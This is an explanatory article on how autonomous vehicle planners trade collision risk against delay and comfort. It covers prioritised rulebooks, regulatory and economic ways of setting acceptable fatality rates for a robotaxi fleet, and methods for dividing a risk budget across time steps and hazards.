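In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. There is a 98% chance that nobody will step into the road and a 0.1% chance that somebody will, whatever the car does. There is a 0.9% chance that a pedestrian will cross if the car slows at all, taking this as a signal to go, and a 1% chance that one will cross only if it brakes hard.

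The collision rule has the highest priority, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort come below both, with no ranking between them. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

| Plan | Chance of collision | Score if it happens | Expected score | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
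| Brake to a stop | 0% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

If the collision rule allows a 0.1% chance of hitting someone, the car keeps going, because that plan breaks no other rule. If the limit is lower, the car has to stop or move over. It moves over if the lane-keeping rule allows a deviation of 1 metre. Otherwise it stops, because lane keeping outranks traffic flow and comfort.

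Other settings make the car slow gently, even though that plan is the most likely to hit someone and its expected collision score is nearly eight times that of keeping speed. Suppose the collision rule considers only the worst case and has a threshold of 200, and the lane-keeping rule doesn't tolerate a full metre of deviation. Keeping speed is then unacceptable because its worst case is 225, while slowing gently is acceptable at 175 and disturbs traffic less than stopping. The collision rule has the highest priority throughout, but how well that protects people depends on the risk measure and threshold.

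The example also leaves out oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn based it on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla swerved to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road, entered the opposite lane, and collided with an oncoming car.

### Merging onto a highway

A car needs to apply its rulebook quickly enough to use it while driving. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes an algorithm that works through the rules in order of priority. For each rule, it keeps the plans that meet the threshold, or those that come closest if it finds none, and then applies the next rule to the plans it kept.

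To search efficiently, the algorithm divides the possible plans into boxes and tests the plan at the centre of each. It assumes a limit on how much risk can differ between similar plans, so each test gives a range for the risk of every plan in that box. It discards boxes that can't contain the best plan and splits the widest remaining box in two. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one.

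Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated car merging between two others at 15 metres per second. The other drivers might respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, were to avoid a collision, not to make the car behind brake hard, to keep a three-second gap and to drive comfortably. Violations of the first three rules were measured by their average in the worst 5% or 10% of 200 simulated cases.

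The algorithm started from a smooth path that ignored the other cars. This path met the collision threshold, but it was uncomfortable and made the car behind brake too hard. The algorithm then found a path that met the first three thresholds and reduced the discomfort score from 0.60 to 0.40. It found this path within 22 milliseconds and ran for about 50 milliseconds in total, which would allow 20 new plans a second.

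The timing excludes the simulations, and the algorithm used about 370 sets of them per run. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulations in practice. The algorithm's guarantee assumes exact risk figures, so it doesn't yet cover errors from using only 200 cases or from a neural network's approximation.

The algorithm took about 0.01 milliseconds on the collision rule and about 34 on comfort. This is how the method should work, since a plan that meets the collision threshold gains nothing from doing better on that rule. The thresholds therefore need close attention. The collision threshold allowed the cars to overlap by an average of 1.5 centimetres in the worst ten of the 200 cases, so a plan could pass with a 15-centimetre overlap, which is a crash, in one of those ten and none in the others. The rule for a three-second gap allowed a shortfall of two seconds,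 so a plan could meet it with a gap of one second.

### What strict priority adds to a threshold

Strict priority differs from a set of caps only when no plan meets every threshold. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, caps alone don't determine which threshold the car should exceed. With a rulebook, the car crosses the lane marking before it accepts too high a risk of collision. Penalties could achieve the same, but the team would have to choose the size of each one, and a large enough saving in time could still outweigh a penalty. Strict priority never lets the car go further over the collision threshold to save time.

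The drawback is that once every plan exceeds the threshold, the system behaves as it would under zero tolerance. If the limit on collision risk is 5% and the only available plans have risks of 7.99% and 8%, the car must choose the first, even if that plan blocks the road for an hour. Rounding both risks to 8% would let the lower-priority rules decide, but the team would have to choose how coarsely to round.

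Below the threshold, strict priority has the same weakness as a cap, since it gives no credit for reducing risk further. A team can change this by adding a lower-priority rule that scores delay plus expected injuries, with a stated weight on injuries relative to delay. So even a team that puts safety first has reason to set this weight as well as a threshold.

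## Setting the level of acceptable risk

Setting a price, cap or threshold requires a number that can't be derived from the mathematics of an objective. Regulators, economists and survey researchers have each developed ways to choose one. To see how far their answers differ, we can ask how many deaths a year would be acceptable in crashes involving a fleet of 3,067 robotaxis, the number of Waymo cars in the Santa Monica investigation. If each car drives ten hours a day at an average of 30 mph, the fleet covers about 336 million miles in 11.2 million hours each year.

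### Doing no worse than human drivers

Most discussions start from positive risk balance, the requirement that an automated system cause less harm overall than the people it replaces. A German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing in 2017. The commission's second rule requires "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). Under its third, unavoidable remaining risks are acceptable once a car meets that condition.

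This approach is attractive because nobody has to put a price on a life. In 2024 about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers covering the fleet's mileage would cause about 4.0 deaths a year. Any lower figure satisfies the German rule. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued for deploying cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers, because people die while everyone waits for better ones. For this fleet, that means 3.6 deaths a year.

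The fleet's allowance depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. Britain has about one road death per 192 million miles, according to figures that Koopman and Widen cite, and using that rate lowers the allowance from 4.0 deaths to 1.7. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of US road deaths but drive a small share of the miles, so excluding them from the comparison lowers the allowance from 4.0 to about 2.8.

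Safety equipment also differs between cars. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than average, entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver could be worse than a human in the same car, and the fleet would still have fewer deaths than average. They call this a "risk subsidy". A team can detect it by comparing its cars with human-driven cars that have equivalent safety equipment.

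Regulators have tried to avoid the worst of these problems by comparing the system with a good driver instead of an average one. On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving, one for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and one that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own, such as the United States. Both require an automated car to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives as the draft's wording.

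Neither set of rules gives a death rate for that driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of the second set. Both sets rely more on a safety case than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is free from unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, but would not favour any one method.

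This flexibility makes sense for rules that must work in both Norway and Japan. But it lets a manufacturer propose both the benchmark and the evidence for meeting it. An approval authority may have trouble rejecting a lenient benchmark if the rules don't set a stricter one.

The UN rules also cover utility, since they forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 Britain proposed guidance on this, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). It would make clear that a car may slow for traffic lights, join a highway from a ramp or wait to turn, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. Neither the rules nor the proposed guidance settles whether a car that passes every parked van at 10 km/h disrupts traffic unreasonably. A manufacturer therefore has to balance risk against delay without a numerical limit on either.

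Regulation No. 185, for countries that require prior approval, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected start date as about a month after the vote. But the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July allows countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

National laws can be less consistent. Nolte and colleagues found that one part of Germany's rules forbids automated cars from endangering life at all, another allows the risk typical of local traffic, and a third calls for evidence that the cars are safer than human-driven ones. Read literally, the first would ban every automated car, the second would allow our fleet to cause about as many deaths as local drivers do, and the third would require fewer.

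### Fixed targets

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on the failure of an airliner's equipment rather than comparing the equipment with a human. Any single failure that would destroy a large aircraft must have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this limit on past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each a hundredth of the total rate.

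The one-in-a-billion target applies to each type of failure separately, and the target for all of them together is a hundred times looser. The one-in-a-billion target also covers only equipment faults. A robotaxi that passes a parked van too fast for its sensors to detect a hazard in time may have no fault, because it is driving as its designers intended.

Other fields set their targets in different units. A widely used international method for assessing drone flights aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Applied to our fleet, that rate would allow 11 deaths a year, nearly three times as many as human drivers would cause. The US aviation regulator permits a space launch if it expects no more than one casualty among the public per 10,000 launches and no more than a one-in-a-million chance of harming any particular person. The collective limit is strict because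 launches are rare, but if every robotaxi made 20 trips a day and each trip counted as a launch, it would allow about 2,200 casualties a year.

The best-known fixed target for automated cars is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 makes the manufacturer responsible for defining acceptable risk and gives this figure only in a footnote, as "indicative". The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these lead to no unreasonable risk.

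At 30 mph the target comes to one death per 300 million miles. That is about 3.6 times as safe as US roads in 2024 but only 1.6 times as safe as the British figure, and it would allow the fleet 1.1 deaths a year. But because the target is counted by the hour, and a car averaging 15 mph takes twice as long over the same trip, it allows that car twice as many deaths per mile. Slowing down past parked vans would therefore raise the fleet's allowance even though it would reduce the risk.

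The same EU regulation sets specific limits for some situations. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car need only slow by 20 km/h before impact. A car that brakes from 60 to 40 km/h would pass, although an impact at 40 km/h can easily kill. The Waymo taxi in Santa Monica slowed from about 27 km/h to under 10. If it struck the girl at close to 10 km/h, it had slowed by only about 18 km/h and would have failed this test, had the test applied in California. A cap on impact speed would have ranked the taxi above the car that hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h.

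In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left the footnote unchanged but added rules for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. These cars must avoid all collisions with anyone who crosses their path. If a child steps out 2 metres ahead, a car with the one-second reaction time and firm braking assumed earlier can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 6 km/h or less. A limit of zero collisions may be bearable in a parking garage, where a car has perhaps 100 metres to go, but on a city street it would remove most of the benefit.

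### Pricing the risk

Setting acceptable risk by human drivers' record or by a fixed target leaves out the cost of more safety. Economists weigh that cost against the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used for 2023. The department values preventing a serious injury at 10.5% of that amount, or about $1.4 million, and an hour of ordinary travel at roughly $20.

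Dividing one by the other makes a serious injury equivalent to about 69,000 hours of delay. At that rate, the best speed in the crosswalk table is 10 km/h, because slowing down from 20 km/h adds only 11,111 hours of delay for each injury it prevents. But that figure counts only the passenger's delay. If six people in cars behind lost the same amount of time, the total would rise to about 78,000 hours per injury prevented, and 20 km/h would be the better speed. So even with the official values, the team has to decide whose delay to count.

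British safety law gives safety more weight. Employers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal mine, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In practice, analysts multiply the value of the harm prevented by a disproportion factor and compare the result with the cost.

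Suppose the fleet causes 2.0 deaths a year, half the human figure, and the operator is considering three measures. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better corner sensors | $6.1 million | 1.0 | $6.1 million |
| Slower driving past parked vans | $12 million | 0.5 | $24 million |
| A second backup computer | $9.2 million | 0.1 | $92 million |

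An ordinary cost-benefit test, which values each death prevented at $13.2 million, justifies only the sensors and leaves 1.0 deaths a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator must adopt any measure costing up to $39.6 million per death prevented, so it must also slow its cars down, which reduces deaths to 0.5 a year. A factor of 10 also requires the backup computer and reduces deaths to 0.4 a year.

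The law doesn't set the factor. In evidence to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the British safety regulator suggested 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The value placed on a life matters just as much. Britain's official value for preventing a road death is a little over £2 million, far below the American one, and would justify only the sensors even with a factor of 3. The gap between the two countries' values partly reflects differences in income and in how researchers estimate the value, and it would be hard to defend to a British pedestrian.

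The procedure also depends on which safety measures the operator has thought of. If an engineer invents a cheaper backup computer next year, that changes what is reasonably practicable. Unlike a fixed cap, the acceptable level of risk therefore keeps falling as technology improves. But a company that doesn't look for new measures will find few that it has to adopt.

British regulators combine this test with outer limits. They generally regard a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the risk of the 4.0 deaths that human drivers would cause were spread evenly across four million residents, each would face a risk of 1 in a million. The risk to each resident from a fleet no safer than human drivers could therefore look broadly acceptable even if the fleet exceeded the EU's indicative target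 more than threefold.

### What the public accepts

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerated. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. The comparison suggested that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but nearby pedestrians don't choose to be exposed to it, so Starr's ratio would imply a much stricter limit on the risk to pedestrians.

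Existing risks may persist because people don't know about them or can't avoid them. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption that current risk is accepted risk by asking 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of these should be safer, which is evidence against the assumption. But they tolerated more risk from voluntary and familiar activities, so Starr seems to have been right about part of the pattern.

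Koopman and Widen cite a later survey about automated cars, by Liu and colleagues (2018), in which respondents considered the cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broadly acceptable only if they were a hundred times as safe. For the fleet, the tolerable level is about 0.8 to 1.0 deaths a year, and the broadly acceptable level is about 0.04. People probably don't have stable views about the difference between four times and a hundred times as safe. Their opinions also vary with where they live. Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards common ethical and safe ‘behaviour’ standards for automated vehicles* that people in richer countries tend to be more pessimistic about these cars' safety.

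The same review mentions a much looser suggestion, from a German research project, that society would reject only a "noticeable" rise in total road casualties. Around 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and a rise of 1%, or 400 deaths, could easily pass for normal variation. Our fleet could therefore be about a hundred times as deadly as human drivers before anyone noticed it in the national total, though people would notice the individual crashes long before that.

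In *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), Geisslinger and colleagues turned such evidence into a limit that a car can apply on the road. They took the idea from drug approval, where regulators weigh risks against benefits. To estimate an accepted risk, they compared automated cars with other ways of travelling and adjusted for ethical and psychological effects on acceptance.

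The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk of each. In the group's published code, it sorts them into five levels, from lowest to highest: paths that are physically impossible, would collide, leave the road, exceed the maximum acceptable risk, or pass every check. It takes the highest level that contains any paths and chooses the one with the best weighted score for risk, comfort and mobility. If no path meets the risk limit, the planner still chooses one in this way. This is less strict than the rulebooks described earlier, which would select whichever path exceeded the limit by the least.

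Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and found that lower limits can reduce risk. This result wasn't guaranteed, because a very low limit could exclude every path, and the planner would then choose as if the limit didn't exist. The experiment supports using a limit in a planner, but it doesn't show how low the limit should be. That choice still depends on the comparison with other kinds of travel, and so on the assumption that people accept the risks they now live with, which Fischhoff's participants mostly did not.

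### A limit that benefits can't move

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured on the roads. Its designers treat the human body's tolerance of a crash as fixed and ask engineers to fit roads, cars and speeds to it. They recommend at most 30 km/h where cars and pedestrians can collide, because most people survive an impact at that speed.

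Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, later put the idea in terms of acceptable risk. Tingvall and Lie (2021), in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, observe that medicine, aviation, rail and workplaces often set a predefined risk limit because the people at risk are passive. Road planners have instead treated road users as active participants who accept the current danger. Tingvall and Lie think this is mostly wrong, since road users depend on safety measures that other people choose. To meet the limits used in other fields, road risk would have to fall to between a hundredth and a thousandth of today's level. Safety would then become a requirement for road designs, and planners could no longer trade it against construction costs or travel time.

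For the fleet, that means between 0.04 and 0.004 deaths a year, or one every 25 to 250 years. The argument that road users are passive is strong for pedestrians, and it fits Starr's finding about imposed risks. It also applies well to robotaxi passengers, who choose the trip but don't control the driving.

The limit can lead to more deaths when only some cars have to meet it. Suppose a company offers a fleet that would cause 0.4 deaths a year, a tenth as many as human drivers cause. That is still ten times even the looser version of the limit. If a regulator refuses the fleet and people keep driving themselves, about 4.0 people die each year instead of 0.4. Tingvall and Lie's limit avoids this result only if it applies to the whole road system, including human drivers and streets, which is the aim of Vision Zero but would take decades to achieve.

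Vision Zero's practical rules can also be less strict than its goal. At the crosswalk, the recommended 30 km/h would still leave 0.8 serious injuries per million passes, whereas weighing injuries against only the passenger's delay, using the American values for both, favoured 10 km/h. The recommendation reduces the severity of crashes more than their frequency.

### One fleet, ten answers

The following table applies the methods to the same 336 million miles a year. The cost-benefit row depends on the three invented safety measures.

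| Method | Acceptable deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Drone target of one death per million hours | 11 |
| Average US driving | 4.0 |
| 10% safer than average US driving | 3.6 |
| US driving without drunk drivers, roughly | 2.8 |
| Average British driving | 1.7 |
| The EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1.1 |
| Four to five times as safe as human drivers | 0.8–1.0 |
| Cost and benefit, with disproportion factors from 1 to 10 | 0.4–1.0 |
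| A hundred times as safe as human drivers | 0.04 |
| Predefined limits from other fields | 0.004–0.04 |

The highest figure is about 2,800 times the lowest. Better data would narrow some of the gaps, such as the one between average and sober drivers, but most of the spread comes from disagreement about what the figure is for. Positive risk balance is meant to keep people from being worse off than they are now. The cost-benefit test is meant to find the point where money would do more good elsewhere, and Tingvall and Lie want to protect people from a level of danger they never agreed to. A team should decide which of these purposes it has before picking a figure.

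Koopman and Widen object that no single risk figure would be enough, however it was calculated. They imagine automated cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. The company could fix that fault, and people would reasonably ask why it hadn't, even though the total looks excellent. And because every car runs the same software, one bad update could cause a cluster of deaths that nobody would expect from the past average.

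Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* therefore includes positive risk balance in the caps described earlier, along with driving defensively, obeying road rules, having no defect that would justify a recall, and not making the transport system as a whole more dangerous. The last cap matters because cheap robotaxi rides may lead people to travel more. A fleet that halves deaths per mile but leads people to travel three times as far causes 50% more deaths. But some of those extra trips will be valuable, for example to people who can't drive, and a cap on total deaths doesn't account for their value.

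Koopman goes further and rejects any single weighted score, because a gain for one group can then offset a loss of safety for another. The stop-sign example supports this, but with several caps, a car that would save many lives has to stay off the road if it exceeds even one. Koopman accepts that this approach may at first save somewhat fewer lives. Whoever sets the caps should therefore estimate how many fewer, and not assume that an extra safety requirement always makes people safer.

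An operator can combine these methods, as the crosswalk example combined a price with a cap. Suppose the operator takes sober human driving as its upper limit, which allows 2.8 deaths a year. The fleet already meets this limit, with 2.0 deaths a year. The operator then uses a disproportion factor of 3 to choose safety measures, which reduce deaths to 0.5 a year. That is also below the EU's indicative target. The operator sets the fleet's risk budget at 0.5 deaths a year and adopts Koopman's separate caps on dangerous patterns such as running stop signs.

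## Dividing the budget over time and hazards

The operator in the last example has a budget of 0.5 deaths a year for 3,067 robotaxis. A car planning its next few seconds can't use a yearly total, so the operator has to divide the budget. The units the operator picks affect how the cars drive.

### The unit of account

At ten hours and 20 trips a day for each car, the same budget takes these forms:

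| Unit | Allowed probability of a death |
|---|---|
| One car for a year | 1 in 6,100 |
| One trip | 1 in 45 million |
| One hour of driving | 1 in 22 million |
| One second of driving | 1 in 81 billion |

A limit stated per small unit of time can sound strict and still allow many deaths. The fleet drives about 40 billion seconds a year, so a limit of one death per billion seconds would allow 40 deaths a year, ten times as many as human drivers would cause over the same distance. A rate also doesn't cap the total, which grows with the amount of driving. If robotaxis took over all US driving at this operator's rate, they would cause about 5,000 deaths a year. That is far fewer than today's 40,000, but the people who approved a budget of 0.5 deaths have not agreed to 5,000.

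The unit also determines whether a car can use more of its risk budget in one part of a trip than in another. Suppose the limit is one serious injury per million trips, and a 20-minute trip passes the parked van and crosswalk once. If the limit applies to the whole trip, the car can pass at 30 km/h, which causes 0.8 injuries per million passes, as long as the rest of the trip adds no more than 0.2. If the limit is spread evenly over the trip's 1,200 seconds, the car is allowed about 0.0008 injuries per million trips in each second. Even passing at 10 km/h would exceed that, because it causes 0.02 injuries per million passes over 14.4 seconds, or about 0.0014 per second, so the car would have to avoid the street.

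If the budget covers a larger unit, such as a trip, a car can concentrate the whole trip's risk on one pedestrian. Limits per trip also have the agglomeration problem described earlier, because a company that made passengers change cars halfway would get two allowances for one journey.

For a task that happens once, the obvious choice is to set one risk budget for the whole task. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct their course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014, *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*).

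### From a total to safety margins

Engineers usually divide a total risk budget using Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. This holds because a step's probability of failure equals the average number of failures at that step, so the sum over all steps is the average number of failures in the plan. Every plan that fails has at least one failure, so this average can't be lower than the probability that the plan fails.

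A planner can therefore meet a total limit Δ in three steps:

1. Split Δ into parts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, one for each time step, that add up to no more than Δ.
2. Turn each part into a safety margin.
3. Find the best path that stays outside the margins.

For an error that follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation σ, the margin is:

m = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability δ. Once the planner has the margins, the third step involves no probabilities, so ordinary path-planning software can do it.

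Suppose a car's sideways position error has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, and the car is allowed a total chance of 1% of touching anything over 20 steps. At two of the steps it passes close to a parked van, and at the other 18 it has plenty of room.

| Division of the 1% | Margin at the 2 tight steps | Margin at the other 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% for every step | 3.29σ, or 99 cm | 3.29σ, or 99 cm |
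| 0.49% for each tight step, 0.0011% for each of the others | 2.58σ, or 77 cm | 4.24σ, or 127 cm |

The unequal division gives the car about 21 centimetres more room beside the van, and the wider margins elsewhere have no drawback. But the risk at the tight steps is now nearly ten times as high, even though the margin there is only a fifth smaller, because large Gaussian errors are so rare.

The division matters much more if engineers know only the average and standard deviation of the error, not its distribution. The margin that is safe for every distribution is then σ × √((1 − δ)/δ), which is 13.4 metres for the equal split and 4.3 metres at the tight steps for the unequal one. Even so, *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) uses margins that rely only on these two quantities and splits the risk equally, calling this the standard approximation.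 *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) also splits the risk equally.

### When adding risks overstates the total

Boole's inequality is nearly exact for small, independent risks. Twenty independent steps with a 0.05% risk each have a 0.995% chance of at least one failure, while the individual risks sum to 1%. The sum is exact if at most one of the failures can happen. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses this to add up the risks from the different things another driver might do next without overstating the total.

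But a car's position errors are not independent. If it has drifted towards the van at one step, it will probably still be too close a moment later, so the sum counts one drift twice. If all 20 failures always happened together, the true risk would be 0.05%, a twentieth of the budget.

Finer time steps make this excess caution worse. With an equal split, going from 20 steps to 200 widens the margin from 3.29 to 3.89 standard deviations, although the car is driving the same road. Coarse steps can miss collisions, because a path can be clear of an obstacle at two successive steps and still cut across its corner in between. Engineers can detect both problems by simulating the finished plan many times at a much finer time scale. Excess caution shows up as a failure rate well below the budget, and missed collisions as a rate above it.

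### Moving risk to where it helps most

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, introduced a method for improving on the equal split. Their "iterative risk allocation" works as follows:

1. Give every step an equal share of the risk and plan the best path.
2. Find the steps where the path doesn't touch its safety margin. The real risk there is lower than the share, so reduce the share part of the way towards the real risk.
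3. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the path does touch its margin.
4. Plan again, and repeat until the path stops improving.

In the van example, suppose the real risk at each of the 18 roomy steps is 0.001%. If the algorithm closes 70% of the gap between each roomy step's share and its real risk, that share drops from 0.05% to 0.0157%. This frees about 0.62% in total, so each tight step's share rises to 0.36%. A single round reduces the margin beside the van from 3.29 to 2.69 standard deviations.

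Each round leaves the path at least as good as before, but the algorithm may settle on a division that isn't the best. Ono and Williams tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle mapping the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle gets sharper data when it stays low, but its chance of hitting the bottom over 100 seconds could not exceed 5%.

| Method | Chance of hitting the bottom | Average planned height | Computing time |
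|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method | under 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
| Planning with 20 random samples | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481 s |

The ellipsoid method draws a region around the vehicle's likely positions and keeps all of it clear of the seafloor. It was so cautious that the vehicle flew almost twice as high as necessary. In *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control* (2011), Vitus and Tomlin measured this method's excess caution at 72.9% in a small case with two constraints, compared with 0.7% for Boole's inequality. The sampling method exceeded the 5% limit and took longer to plan the dive than the dive would last. A plan that used exactly 5% would fly at a height between 51.1 and 55.2 metres, so iterative allocation came within about 8% of the best possible height.

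In the best division, every part of the budget has the same shadow price. Suppose that loosening the limit at highway merges would save 5,000 hours per additional injury, while tightening it at crosswalks would add 1,111 hours per injury avoided. Moving one expected injury from crosswalks to merges would then save about 3,900 hours without changing the total number of expected injuries. It would also move risk from pedestrians to people in cars, whose injuries are weighted equally in this calculation.

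### Replanning can renew the budget

An autonomous car carries out only the first moment of each plan, then senses the road again and makes a new plan. If every plan gets a fresh risk allowance, the total risk can be far higher than the designer intended.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, give the example of a racetrack with two sharp curves and a 10% limit on the chance of crashing in either. Taking the first curve at 100 mph carries a 10% risk, taking the second at 90 mph also carries 10%, and 70 mph is safe on both. The car plans to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70, which meets the limit. If it survives the first curve, it replans with a new 10% allowance and takes the second at 90. The total risk is:

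0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%

The excess grows with the length of the plan. Suppose each plan covers 25 steps and has a risk allowance for all of them. In the worst case, the car uses the whole allowance on the first step and does the same in every later plan, so it takes on 25 times the intended risk. No single plan exceeds its limit, so to find the problem engineers have to add up the risk of the steps the car actually carried out.

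Huang and colleagues prevent this by tracking how much of the risk budget remains. The car starts with an initial budget and may receive a small addition at each step. It looks for a plan whose estimated risk, including the risk of an emergency stop from each point along the way, fits within the remaining budget. It then carries out the first step and deducts that step's risk and the risk of having to stop immediately afterwards. If no plan fits, it brakes. On the racetrack, the first curve uses up the budget, so the car takes the second at 70 mph.

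The total risk provably can't exceed the starting balance plus the additions if the car starts in a situation where an acceptable plan exists. The proof relies on accurate predictions of other vehicles and counts a stationary car as safe, even if something hits it.

They then set a limit of 1% and simulated 1,000 encounters with a bus-sized vehicle turning left at a junction. The driving cost is the quantity each planner is designed to keep low.

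| Planner | Collisions | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, never revised | 0.7% | 24.7 |
| Replanning with a fresh 1% each time | 0.1% | 24.2 |
| Replanning with optimistic predictions | 1.5% | 23.9 |
| Running account | 1.0% | 24.0 |

Renewing the allowance did no harm here because the junction had only one risky moment. The planner that renewed its allowance was also cautious because it assumed it would get no further observations of the other vehicle. Huang and colleagues count the running account as a success because it used the full 1% without exceeding it. But compared with the planner that renewed its allowance, it reduced the driving cost by less than 1% and had ten times as many collisions. An operator that also penalized collisions would probably have preferred the more cautious planner.

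The running account did better in a harder test with three tractor-trailers and a collision risk limit of one in a million per manoeuvre, where its driving cost was 9.6% below that of the planner with the renewed allowance. Neither planner had a collision in 1,000 trials, but checking such a limit would take millions. Huang and colleagues equate this limit with roughly one collision per year of operation, on a par with human drivers in trailer yards. The conversion works because a year contains about 1.3 million periods of 25 seconds, the length of each plan.

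They also ran the planner on a real 12-tonne truck, which turned into an aisle while avoiding virtual trucks and replanned 20 times a second. The balance started at one in 100,000 and grew by one in a million per step. If a step lasted one second, as in the simulations, the additions alone would permit one collision in about 280 hours. If the balance grew every time the truck replanned, they would permit one in about 14 hours. These rates were harmless with virtual trucks, but a team should convert an allowance per step into an allowance per year before using it on a road.

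A planner that redivides its risk while driving also has to work quickly. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) choose the division together with one of 125 prepared rules for correcting the vehicle's course. A rule that corrects errors strongly makes the vehicle's future position more predictable, so it needs less risk or a smaller margin. With one obstacle, their fastest version took an average of 0.35 seconds per plan, compared with 224 seconds for an exhaustive search. That is still too slow for the simulated vehicle, which moves in steps of 0.1 seconds. The method also doesn't guarantee that a vehicle with an acceptable plan now will find another at the next step. Huang and colleagues use the emergency stop to cover that case.

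### Separate limits for separate hazards

Some planners let the user state a goal and its permitted risk together. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes one called p-Sulu. A user can ask it, for example, for a plan that reaches one place by way of another within half an hour and keeps the chance of failure below 0.001%.

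In simulated flights of a small passenger aircraft in Massachusetts, the user allowed the p-Sulu planner a 10% chance of missing the right runway at either end, 10% of missing a scenic area and 0.01% of entering a no-fly zone. On the first flight, p-Sulu's plan had failure rates of 9.1%, 8.5% and 0.003%. An older planner that ignored uncertainty entered a no-fly zone 37% of the time. Over three flights, p-Sulu's plans scored about 12% to 14% higher than the older planner's on a measure roughly proportional to fuel use. Each took between one and seven minutes to compute, so p-Sulu was suitable for planning before take-off but not during the flight.

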